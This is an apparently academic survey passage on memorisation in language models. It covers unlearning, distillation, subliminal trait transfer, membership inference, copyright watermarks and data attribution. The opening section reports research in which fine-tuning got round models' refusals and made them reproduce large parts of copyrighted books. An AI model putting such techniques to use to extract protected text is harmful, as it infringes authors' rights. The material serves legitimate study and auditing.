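*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) gives the most striking evidence that models can suppress memorized text without erasing it. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. As sold, these models refuse to produce long passages from such books. After fine-tuning on a creative-writing task using books outside the test set, they reproduced up to 85–90% of a test book, including single passages of more than 460 words. These figures exclude phrases that already appeared in the prompts.

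The percentages give the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words, pooled over 100 generated passages for each excerpt, so a score of 85% does not mean that the model wrote out 85% of the book in order. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but more than three quarters of that came from runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% from runs of 50 or more. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 7.4% on the same measure, and its longest run was 26 words, so common phrases explain only a small part of the result. For some books, long runs alone cover much of the text. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

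The clearest comparison uses Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta released both the base model, which was only pretrained, and the version it then tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the coverage Liu and colleagues measured at each stage.

| Version of Llama-3.1-405B | Share of a book covered |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92% |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.5–24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on another author's novels | 49.7–80.3% |

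The base model also produced a run of 2,680 words. Instruction tuning therefore hid most of the memorised text without erasing it, which matters because some courts have given weight to developers' safeguards against copying. Later fine-tuning did not return coverage to the base model's highest level. Instruction tuning may have erased some of the text, or the later fine-tuning may have failed to recover all of it.

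Two controls, both tested on *The Handmaid's Tale*, help identify where the text came from. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels revived about as much of the book as fine-tuning on a modern author. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages, so learning the task is not enough to revive them. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which almost certainly included Woolf but not the machine-written stories. That is plausible, but the stories also differ from literary novels in style, and the control does not separate the two explanations. Either way, the long passages must have come from pretraining, because the fine-tuning data did not contain them.

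What happens to books that a model saw only once is much less clear. The test books include many bestsellers and prizewinners, and a book's coverage rose with its number of Goodreads ratings (a rank correlation of 0.70). Popular books are likely to appear in the training data many times, as full copies, excerpts and quotations, which makes memorisation more likely. The developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot count the copies. If fine-tuning failed to get a model to reproduce an obscure novel, the model might never have memorised it, might have lost it during pretraining, or might still store it in a form that the test did not detect.

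A model's ability to reproduce a novel does not show how much the novel affects the model's other outputs, such as how it answers questions about tax law or how well it writes fiction.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is a deliberate attempt to erase the influence of chosen training data, known as the forget set. Exact unlearning must give the same result as training again without that data. Because training is random, the weights need not match those of one particular retrained model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, require the probability distribution over weights that unlearning produces to equal the one that retraining would produce, so agreement on a list of test questions is not enough.

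Retraining from scratch satisfies this by definition, but takes as much computation as the original training. An early method called SISA reduces the computation by dividing the data into shards and training a separate model on each. With 50 equal shards, removing one document means retraining on at most 2% of the data. But each model also learns from only 2% of the data, which is a serious drawback for language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that even partial retraining is too expensive for models with billions of weights.

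Exact unlearning also removes only the influence of the documents in the forget set, and the rest of the training data may contain the same information. A model retrained without one page that gives the Moon's diameter will still learn it from the others. To remove a novel, the forget set would have to include reviews, quotations and pirated copies, or the new model might still reproduce parts of it. A request to remove a fact or an ability is harder to define, because people may not know which documents the model learned it from.

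Approximate methods start from the finished model. One group uses the influence function to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set, and changes them by that amount. Most methods for language models instead continue training, with a loss such as

J(θ) = −a · L(forget set; θ) + b · L(retained data; θ) + c · ‖θ − θ̂‖²

where θ̂ stands for the original weights and *a*, *b* and *c* set the balance. The first term has a minus sign, so training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The second preserves its performance on other data, and the third, which is optional, keeps the weights close to where they started. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic, or train it on wrong answers.

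Unlearning by raising the loss on a passage doesn't train the model to match one that never saw the passage. It can make the model actively avoid the passage, which a model trained without it would have no reason to do. Small changes near the output can also be enough to raise the loss. According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), such changes can distort accuracy and other standard scores while leaving the model's internal features intact.

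### When removed knowledge returns

A common way to test unlearning is to train the model briefly on related material and see whether the removed knowledge comes back. This is convincing only if the extra training could not have taught the answers. Deeb and Roger therefore used facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Any improvement beyond what a model without the knowledge would show must come from information still in the weights.

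For information learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning, under all three methods tested and at settings that left other abilities largely intact. The questions were multiple choice, so the figure includes lucky guesses. The share of knowledge recovered is somewhat lower, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived. Unlearning seemed more robust when the facts came from a recent round of fine-tuning. Researchers often test unlearning by teaching a model invented facts and then removing them, because this lets them know exactly what the model learned. Such tests may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

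Extra training can revive removed knowledge even when the new text is unrelated to the removed topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the advantage an earlier benchmark had suggested for closely related text disappeared when every dataset got the same number of training steps and the best results were compared. Some of the benchmark's related datasets were larger and so had given the model more training. For questions about Harry Potter, training on meaningless filler text revived about as much knowledge as training on passages about the books.

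Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form matters more than subject in restoring unlearned facts. They took a model that had learned about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tested whether it could still give their full names. Further training on other facts about those ten restored few names, while training on questions with the same wording about different authors restored many more. Unlearning had apparently suppressed a way of answering as much as the names themselves, so practice in answering that way brought names back. When the researchers reworded the examples to be unlearned in many different ways beforehand, much less came back.

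Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something removes the underlying ability. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. But when they trained both models further on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to match the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern when the ability to be removed was multiplication and division.

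Two models can therefore behave alike and still differ in what they retain from their training data. Someone who tested only their outputs would conclude that neither depends on Korean text, but training both further would reveal a large difference in how they respond. These models were small, with 100 million weights in the language experiment, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's data, so the trace of one book would be far harder to detect.

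Xu and colleagues point out that even after a text's influence is removed from the weights, a deployed system may keep copies of the text in search indexes, caches and stored conversations, any of which can bring it back into the model's answers.

### What a student model inherits

The third model in that experiment was made by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In *soft* distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In *hard* distillation, it trains on text the teacher has written, which is one kind of synthetic data. Developers use both to make smaller and cheaper models.

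Lee and colleagues found that distillation can turn suppression into something close to erasure. They applied unlearning to a model and then distilled it into a network with random weights. The student kept the wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted ones, in some cases almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data. In a version that needed less computation, they mixed the old weights with random noise instead of replacing them completely. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. A fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it is unlikely to pick up knowledge that no longer appears in them.

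A student model can learn memorised text that appears in its teacher's outputs, but it seems to learn little of it. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million passages and distilled it into a student with 1.4 billion. They also fine-tuned a baseline model of the student's size directly on the same passages. The teacher memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%, although the student predicted new text slightly better than the baseline.

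Borkar and colleagues isolated what came from the teacher by looking at the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. The student had memorised 18 of them (0.9%) after soft distillation and 50 after hard distillation. Nearly everything else the students memorised was easy text that the baseline had memorised too.

Both students in these figures were trained on at least some of the original data. The soft-distilled student trained on the same passages as its teacher, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. The hard-distilled student trained on the first 50 tokens of each passage followed by the teacher's continuation. Where the teacher had memorised a passage, its continuation would have contained the original words, so the student would have trained on those too. Borkar and colleagues also cite a study of translation models in which students usually inherited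 their teacher's memorisation, so the low rates may not hold for every kind of model.

Distillation can pass on a text's content without its wording. As with the reworded biographies, a student model whose teacher summarises a book could learn the plot without being able to reproduce a sentence.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a certain animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, but a student model trained on the remaining numbers still acquired the preference. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not in tests with independently initialised models.

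A short calculation makes the role of the shared base clearer. Suppose the teacher's weights are the base model's weights plus a shift Δ, and the student starts from the base. For an input *x*, let J(x) be the matrix that records how the outputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

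η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is η · ‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. Unless it is zero, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the input, and that direction includes the change that produced the preference. If the student starts from different weights, Δ no longer describes the difference between the two models and the argument fails.

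Two studies from 2026 complicate this account. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when the whole model was fine-tuned. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the prompt used in its fine-tuning, compared with 13% with no prompt and 9% before training. Nief and colleagues consider the effect too fragile to be a reliable channel.

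Tang, Anand and Paulo reached a different conclusion in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). They observed the effect in a small Pythia model even when they fine-tuned all its weights, and found that teacher and student need not share a base model. They compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

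| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
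| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

This kind of transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. The frequencies of the numbers in the teacher's sequences may explain part of the effect. When Tang and colleagues replaced those sequences with random numbers that occurred at the same frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40–92% of the effect, and OLMo students 5–36%.

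It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that experiments with a teacher that favours an animal cannot show whether the student learns the preference or only becomes more likely to produce the concept.

### Dependence at second hand

In most of these experiments the researchers put the trait into the teacher directly, so the results do not establish that a document's influence can pass from one model to the next. In one experiment that comes closer, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on documents that describe the bear as the animal people love most. The student never saw these documents. It wrote its own continuations of ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities for them. The student's preference for bears rose. As the researchers removed the statements about bears from more of the teacher's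 documents, this preference fell steadily, and it became negligible once they had removed all the statements.

Changing the teacher's data indirectly changed the student. The teacher's probabilities included those for animal names, so the route was not especially hidden, and leaving those names out of the training loss greatly reduced the effect. The effect also took hundreds of documents written for the purpose and used late in the teacher's training, so the result is weak evidence about the influence of one ordinary page in a pretraining corpus.

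The definition of influence extends naturally to this case. For a document *x* in the teacher's training data and a target text *t*,

second-hand influence = (average loss on *t* of students whose teachers trained without *x*) − (average loss on *t* of students whose teachers trained with *x*)

Each altered teacher has to generate its own outputs for its students, because reusing the original teacher's outputs would leave out the whole effect. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for a single pretraining document, and doing so would require many training runs of both the teacher and the student.

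The other relations are easier to judge. A novel is in the student's training set only if the developer put it there or the teacher reproduced it. The test for memorisation applies to the student's own weights, however the text reached them. The student can learn the plumber's phone number only if the teacher's outputs contain the digits in some form. It will almost certainly learn the Moon's diameter, but it won't depend on any one page for it any more than the teacher did.

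What a successor model retains depends on how developers build it. If they continue training the old weights, the successor starts with everything those weights still hold, including text the old model had stopped producing. If they train a new network on the old model's outputs, it inherits mainly what those outputs contain, and a book the old model never quotes or discusses may leave hardly any trace. The new network may also train on a fresh copy of the web, which could include the same book. To separate the two sources, an auditor would need to know which model produced each synthetic text and what that model had trained on.

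## Testing from outside whether a model learned from given data

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders such as novelists and regulators usually have to look for evidence in a model's behaviour. Some services return only text, while others also return the probability the model gave to each token. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with open weights. With such access, an outsider can test whether the training data included a particular text or collection. Testing whether one model descends from another also requires records from the older model's developer.

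Any test of whether a model trained on a text will sometimes flag texts that the model never trained on. The share of such texts that it flags is its false-positive rate, and even when this rate is low, most flags can be wrong. Suppose a regulator screens 100,000 documents, 200 of them from the training data, with a test that flags 3.8% of training documents and 1% of all others. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured these two rates for documents that a model had seen once, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The test would flag about 8 documents correctly and 998 wrongly. If half the documents had come from the training data, 79% of the flags would be correct. Neither calculation is possible without knowing the test's false-positive rate.

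### From a loss threshold to reference models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference for machine learning and tried it on commercial classifiers from Google and Amazon. The simplest version applies a threshold to the average loss per token. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this produces many false positives because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

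Calibration is meant to correct for how hard each text is to predict. One method divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after compression with the file-compression program zlib, because repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. Another, called Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, on the assumption that these probabilities are more likely to be very low if the model wasn't trained on the text.

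A more direct correction uses a reference model that did not train on the text:

score(x) = L(x; θ_ref) − L(x; θ)

The score is positive if the tested model predicts the text better than the reference does. The ideal reference would be the same model trained without *x*. The score would then measure the text's self-influence in that pair of runs.

The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. It fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and compares how probable the tested model's loss is under each curve. Suppose the models trained without a text have an average loss of 3.0 on it, those trained with it have an average of 2.9, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.85 is then about 2.7 times as probable for a model trained on the text. But keeping the false-positive rate at 1% requires a threshold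 of about 2.77, and only 9% of the models trained on the text have a loss below that.

Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The test in this example has a respectable-sounding AUC of 0.76 but misses nine members out of ten.

LiRA typically needs dozens of reference models, trained under conditions that match the original. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes an alternative, RMIA, that needs fewer because it also compares the text with many other texts. If a service returns only text, a tester cannot calculate the loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes measuring how much the model's continuations of a passage overlap with the actual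 continuation.

### Results on large language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out whether earlier tests had failed only because they used too little compute. They applied LiRA to models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, but rose to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights after ten passes.

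Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. That is more than the 500 expected by chance, but the other 287 would have been wrongly identified as training data. Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the 713 texts from the model. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so evidence that a text was in the training data did not indicate that the model could reproduce it in practice.

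Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. They had 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for type, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The original model had the same training apart from these replacements, so it was an almost ideal reference.

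For previously unseen documents inserted once into the training data, the probability per token rose by about 2.2% more than for their left-out partners. The inserted document gained more in 85% of pairs, but the AUC was only 0.767, and the test detected just 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document raised the detection rate to 8.8%. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566.

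The result depended heavily on the kind of text. With a separate threshold for each kind, the test detected 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition made detection easier, and the test detected 79% of papers with eight copies in the data, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average effect remained for documents inserted once.

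*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 existing methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, using texts matched for features such as date, quality and vocabulary. The simple zlib method had the best AUC, 0.68. Scores improved with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. Collections of school mathematics problems were much easier to detect, with AUCs near 0.9 for the better methods, while the average on pretraining text was 0.55. Shi and colleagues did not match the texts for difficulty, which may explain some of the zlib method's success. Banaei and colleagues did match for difficulty and measured an AUC of 0.517 for zlib, but the two studies also differed in model size and in how often the models had seen the texts.

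### Differences in date, style and subject

Earlier studies reported AUCs of 0.8 or more for language models, largely because they compared texts that differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members (texts in the training data) and pages from after 2023 as non-members. An older model predicts the newer pages less accurately because they contain events and names that were not in its training data. The test then measures a page's date, so it would also label old pages as members when the model had never trained on them.

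*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed the problem by using classifiers that did not use the model. These classifiers told members from non-members better than the published tests did. In *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on every released dataset for which researchers had collected the non-members afterwards. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) ran a membership test on Wikipedia pages held out of training and pages written after 2023. The test separated the two groups even though the model had trained on neither.

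Style can have the same effect. In one part of Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the inserted papers came from LaTeX files, the source format of many scientific papers, while the papers paired with them came from PDFs. The original model had not trained on the inserted papers, yet it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared both groups in the same format.

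A mismatch between members and non-members can also hide real evidence. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups for web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the plain loss test rose by 0.29 and that of the zlib method fell by 0.31. Because a mismatch can shift the AUC in either direction, its effect is hard to correct for.

Subject matter can also confound the test, even with an excellent reference model. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers, and the model became better at predicting other scientific papers too. The log-probability per token of papers they had left out rose by 0.042, while inserting a particular paper added only 0.023. If a model predicts a physicist's paper unusually well, the reason may therefore be that it was trained on other people's work in physics.

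Researchers with access to the training order can avoid most of these problems. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a test that takes a model partway through training on a shuffled dataset and compares texts it has already seen with texts it has not yet reached. A classifier that used only the words in the texts scored 0.505, about chance, at telling the two groups apart, and existing membership tests had limited success.

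### Why these tests cannot prove training on a text

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests would not solve the problem. The false-positive rate that matters in an accusation is

P(the test flags *x* | the model trained on the rest of the data but not on *x*)

Measuring it would require training the model many times without *x*. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, and they couldn't afford the computation. Testing the finished model on other texts is no substitute, because *x* may happen to be easy for this particular model.

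Zhang and colleagues also reject the usual workarounds. One uses texts from after the training cutoff for comparison, but these differ in date. Comparing only texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces that difference, but developers may have collected some sources much earlier, and the published cutoff may be wrong. Another approach compares a published work with its unpublished drafts, but final versions tend to be more polished, and publication changes what other people write.

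They illustrate this point with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about him. A fair comparison would need a version of the internet in which those pages were about Leo Osborne.

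Near-duplicates cause a similar difficulty. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score may come from related versions of a record, so it cannot prove that training used that exact record. This matters for licensing claims because a developer may have had permission to use one copy but not another. A developer could also try to avoid detection by paraphrasing the training data. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), this can defeat existing tests because they rely so much on exact wording.

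When a model's training recipe and data are open, researchers can retrain it without the disputed text and use the result as a reference. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference retrained with a different data order worked almost as well as the ideal one, though the tests still missed most single documents. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model this way, so a positive result might justify asking the developer for records, but it doesn't provide a reliable error rate for a court.

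### Randomised markers

Zhang and colleagues accept long word-for-word reproduction as proof, but many models will not reproduce a text they trained on. An owner who plans ahead has another option. Before publication, the owner draws a marker at random from *N* possible strings, such as nine-digit numbers, and hides it in the text. Later the owner ranks the possible strings by the model's loss, as in the canary experiments, and claims a match only if the real marker is among the first *k*. Then

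false-positive rate ≤ k/N

If the model had no contact with the marker, its ranking cannot depend on which of the *N* possible strings the owner drew. Ties aside, the marker therefore has a *k*/*N* chance of ranking in the first *k* places. With 1,000 possible strings and *k* = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the training data or procedure. But the draw must be random and the marker must not influence other pages, so a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code works better than an invented character whom readers might discuss.

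This guarantee limits false accusations but does not ensure that the test detects anything. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid markers in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens. Medium-length markers repeated 100 times in a book were undetectable. Markers of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, but those repetitions total 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment.

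Spreading a marker over many documents is more practical, so the method suits newspapers and large websites better than novelists. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied random strings and random substitutions of lookalike characters as markers. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on long computer-generated codes already in its training data, and could reliably detect those that appeared at least 90 times. A larger dataset made markers harder to detect, but a larger model compensated for this.

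Developers can filter out odd strings and remove exact duplicates, so later methods use less conspicuous markers:

- *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of one sequence.
- *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method that publishes one of several watermarked rephrasings and later compares its probability with those of the private versions.
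- *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses invented facts, which the owner can check by asking the model questions.
- *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a test for secretly chosen pairs of words that occur together unusually often in a model's text.

The last two work without token probabilities. None of these methods helps with books that are already in circulation.

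### Tests on whole collections

Evidence too weak to show whether a model learned from one document can become strong when combined over many. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, inserting a document raised its log-probability per token by an average of 0.0221 more than its partner's, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The average over 13 pairs has a standard error of 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086, so the expected difference is about 2.6 standard errors above zero. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting the collection at a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows how much this depends on the reference model.

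| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Retrained model with a different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Original model, with the same data order | 0.767 | 13 |

These numbers apply only if the owner has comparable texts that the model did not train on. Averaging removes random noise but not a consistent difference between the groups. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that they had never added to the training data with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

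A newspaper might set up a fair comparison by writing articles in matched pairs and tossing a coin to decide which one of each pair to publish, but few newspapers would want to withhold half their work. Even then, other sites might quote the published articles. A novelist with three books has far less material to combine in such a test.

Some tests of whether a model was trained on a collection of data need only the text the model produces. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes fine-tuning the model on part of the collection. If the model has seen the collection before, its outputs should change more than they would after fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, because the extra training revives what it had partly forgotten. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents another text-only method, which can fail if the developer used less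 than half of the collection. Both methods still need a suitable comparison to show what a model would do without the data.

### Descent from another model

The developer of an open-weight model may want to know whether a competitor's product is a modified copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues published a test for this in October 2025. It relies on models assigning slightly higher likelihood to texts that came later in their training. If the competitor fine-tuned the developer's model, its product should retain some trace of the original's training order.

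The test takes a random sample of training sequences, asks the suspect model for the log-probability of each, and calculates

ρ = rank correlation(log-probability, position in training)

Subtracting the log-probability from an unrelated reference model removes some of the variation in difficulty. If the developer shuffled the data, an independently trained model cannot reflect that order, even if it trained on the same texts. The expected correlation is then zero and its random variation follows a known distribution, so the test can give an exact p-value. This is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the models were trained independently. With a million sequences, the standard error is about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero.

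In this test, shuffling the data serves the same purpose as drawing a marker at random. Developers shuffle their data anyway for other reasons, so they can apply the test to models they have already released.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million for all but six. Four of the six were versions of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, and three of those four had become much worse at predicting their original training text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the base model. They also found that a widely used Pythia model had almost certainly been trained on a different version of the Pile from the one in its documentation.

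The tester can estimate the suspect model's token probabilities from its predictions, so the model need not provide them. Testing is harder when the tester has only text that someone else generated. Matching phrases in that text against the ordered training data required several hundred thousand tokens, even for an unmodified model. Retraining copies of the original model on reshuffled data reduced this to a few hundred tokens, but in small models this version of the test lost its power after fairly modest fine-tuning.

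The main obstacle for outsiders is that the test requires the training data in the order the model saw it. The original developer has this, and anyone can obtain it for open projects such as Pythia and OLMo, but a novelist or a regulator cannot run the test when only a closed developer has the ordered data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check a result. Their experiments covered fine-tuned and merged models, and do not show that the test would detect a student model trained from random weights on another model's outputs.

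### Presence, descent and contribution

The tests support different claims.

| Test | Who can run it | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of one text | Anyone with suitable access to the model | The model finds the text unusually easy, possibly because it trained on it |
| Randomised marker | An owner who planted it before publication | The model trained on the marked text or a copy of it |
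| Whole collection | An owner with comparable unused texts | The model trained on at least part of the collection |
| Training order | Anyone with the ordered training data | The model descends from that training run |

None of these tests shows that a text contributed to a particular output. A membership score reflects the text's influence on itself, I(x ⇒ x), whereas a claim about an output *t* requires I(x ⇒ t), which may be close to zero. A newspaper could use a hidden marker to prove that a model trained on its report of an election, but the model's answer about who won may depend very little on that report, just as its answer about the Moon's diameter depends very little on any one page.

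A model can also be linked to data through the model it descends from. Suppose an open model's records list a novel in its training data, and the training-order test shows that a commercial product descends from that model. The novel is then part of the history of the product's weights, even if the company never handled a copy. But the test does not show that the product still holds any detectable trace of the novel.

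## Whether a single output can be traced to particular works

A newspaper may be able to prove that a model trained on its reports, but this would not show whether any report shaped a particular answer. Research on attribution usually assumes that a small part of the training data accounts for a given output. *LMD3* (2024) calls this the "data attribution hypothesis" and notes that researchers often don't state the assumption that the part is small.

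The case against tracing a single output to particular works has four premises. A model can often learn the same thing from many documents, so it doesn't depend on any particular one. Each document matters less as training sets grow. Training is partly random, so some of what a model does isn't caused by its data. And methods that seem to find an output's sources may only find documents that resemble it. There is good evidence for all four premises, but it rules out less than it first appears to.

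### When either of two documents is enough

Suppose pages A and B state the same fact, and a model can learn it from either. The model scores 1 if it gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Removing only A from the training data leaves the score at 1 because the model can still learn the fact from B, so A's leave-one-out effect is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason. Removing both pages lowers the score from 1 to 0.

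The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that credits each contributor with its average added value over all orders of joining. If two contributors, A and B, each add 1 when joining first and 0 when joining second, each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

The opposite case is an answer that needs both pages, perhaps because one names a woman's employer and the other gives the employer's address.

| Measure | Either page is enough | Both pages are needed |
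|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each page | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each page | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Effect of removing both pages | 1 | 1 |

Both cases have one answer to share credit for, but the leave-one-out effects add up to 0 in one and 2 in the other. Shapley values always add up to the total, but they are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the model could have done without a page. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly proves that a model still gets half the credit when it exactly duplicates another.

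Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out the general case. They divide the training data into groups of interchangeable examples, where a model learns as much from any one member as from the whole group. If a group has *m* members and is worth ρ, each member has a Shapley value of ρ/*m* and, if *m* is at least 2, a leave-one-out effect of 0. With 2,000 interchangeable pages on the Moon's diameter, each would get a Shapley value of 1/2,000 of the group's worth. Real pages are seldom perfectly interchangeable, but the example shows why a fixed score can mislead, because a page adds ρ if the model has seen no other member of its group and nothing if it has.

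The redundancy premise is therefore right about leave-one-out effects. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) makes the same point about two copyright owners with nearly identical data, whose scores would both be close to zero. But a score near zero only means that the model could have done about as well without that owner's data, not that the data contributed nothing, so dividing the credit requires another rule.

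### Fairness in the choice of rule

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists four conditions, and the Shapley value is the only rule that meets them all. An example that never changes the result must get a score of zero. Two examples that always have the same effect must get equal scores. The scores must add up to the total value. An example's score for several tasks together must be the sum of its scores for each. The second condition is a judgement about fairness, which no experiment on a model could confirm or refute.

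Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, object to that condition because it rewards copying. If someone duplicates a dataset and a developer trains on both versions, the copy gets half the credit without adding any information. Their asymmetric version of the Shapley value averages only over orders that add the originals before the copies.

Suppose one person writes a page and another publishes nine copies of it. If each page counts as a separate contributor, the copier gets 9/10 of the credit. If each person counts as one contributor, the copier gets half. If the original takes priority over copies, the copier gets nothing. The model behaves the same under all three rules, so measuring its behaviour more accurately would not help anyone choose between them.

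Crediting originals first also requires knowing which page is the original. Publication dates might identify the original of a news report that other sites copied. They are less useful for a fact like the Moon's diameter, because thousands of authors took it from earlier sources and the astronomers who measured it may have written none of the pages.

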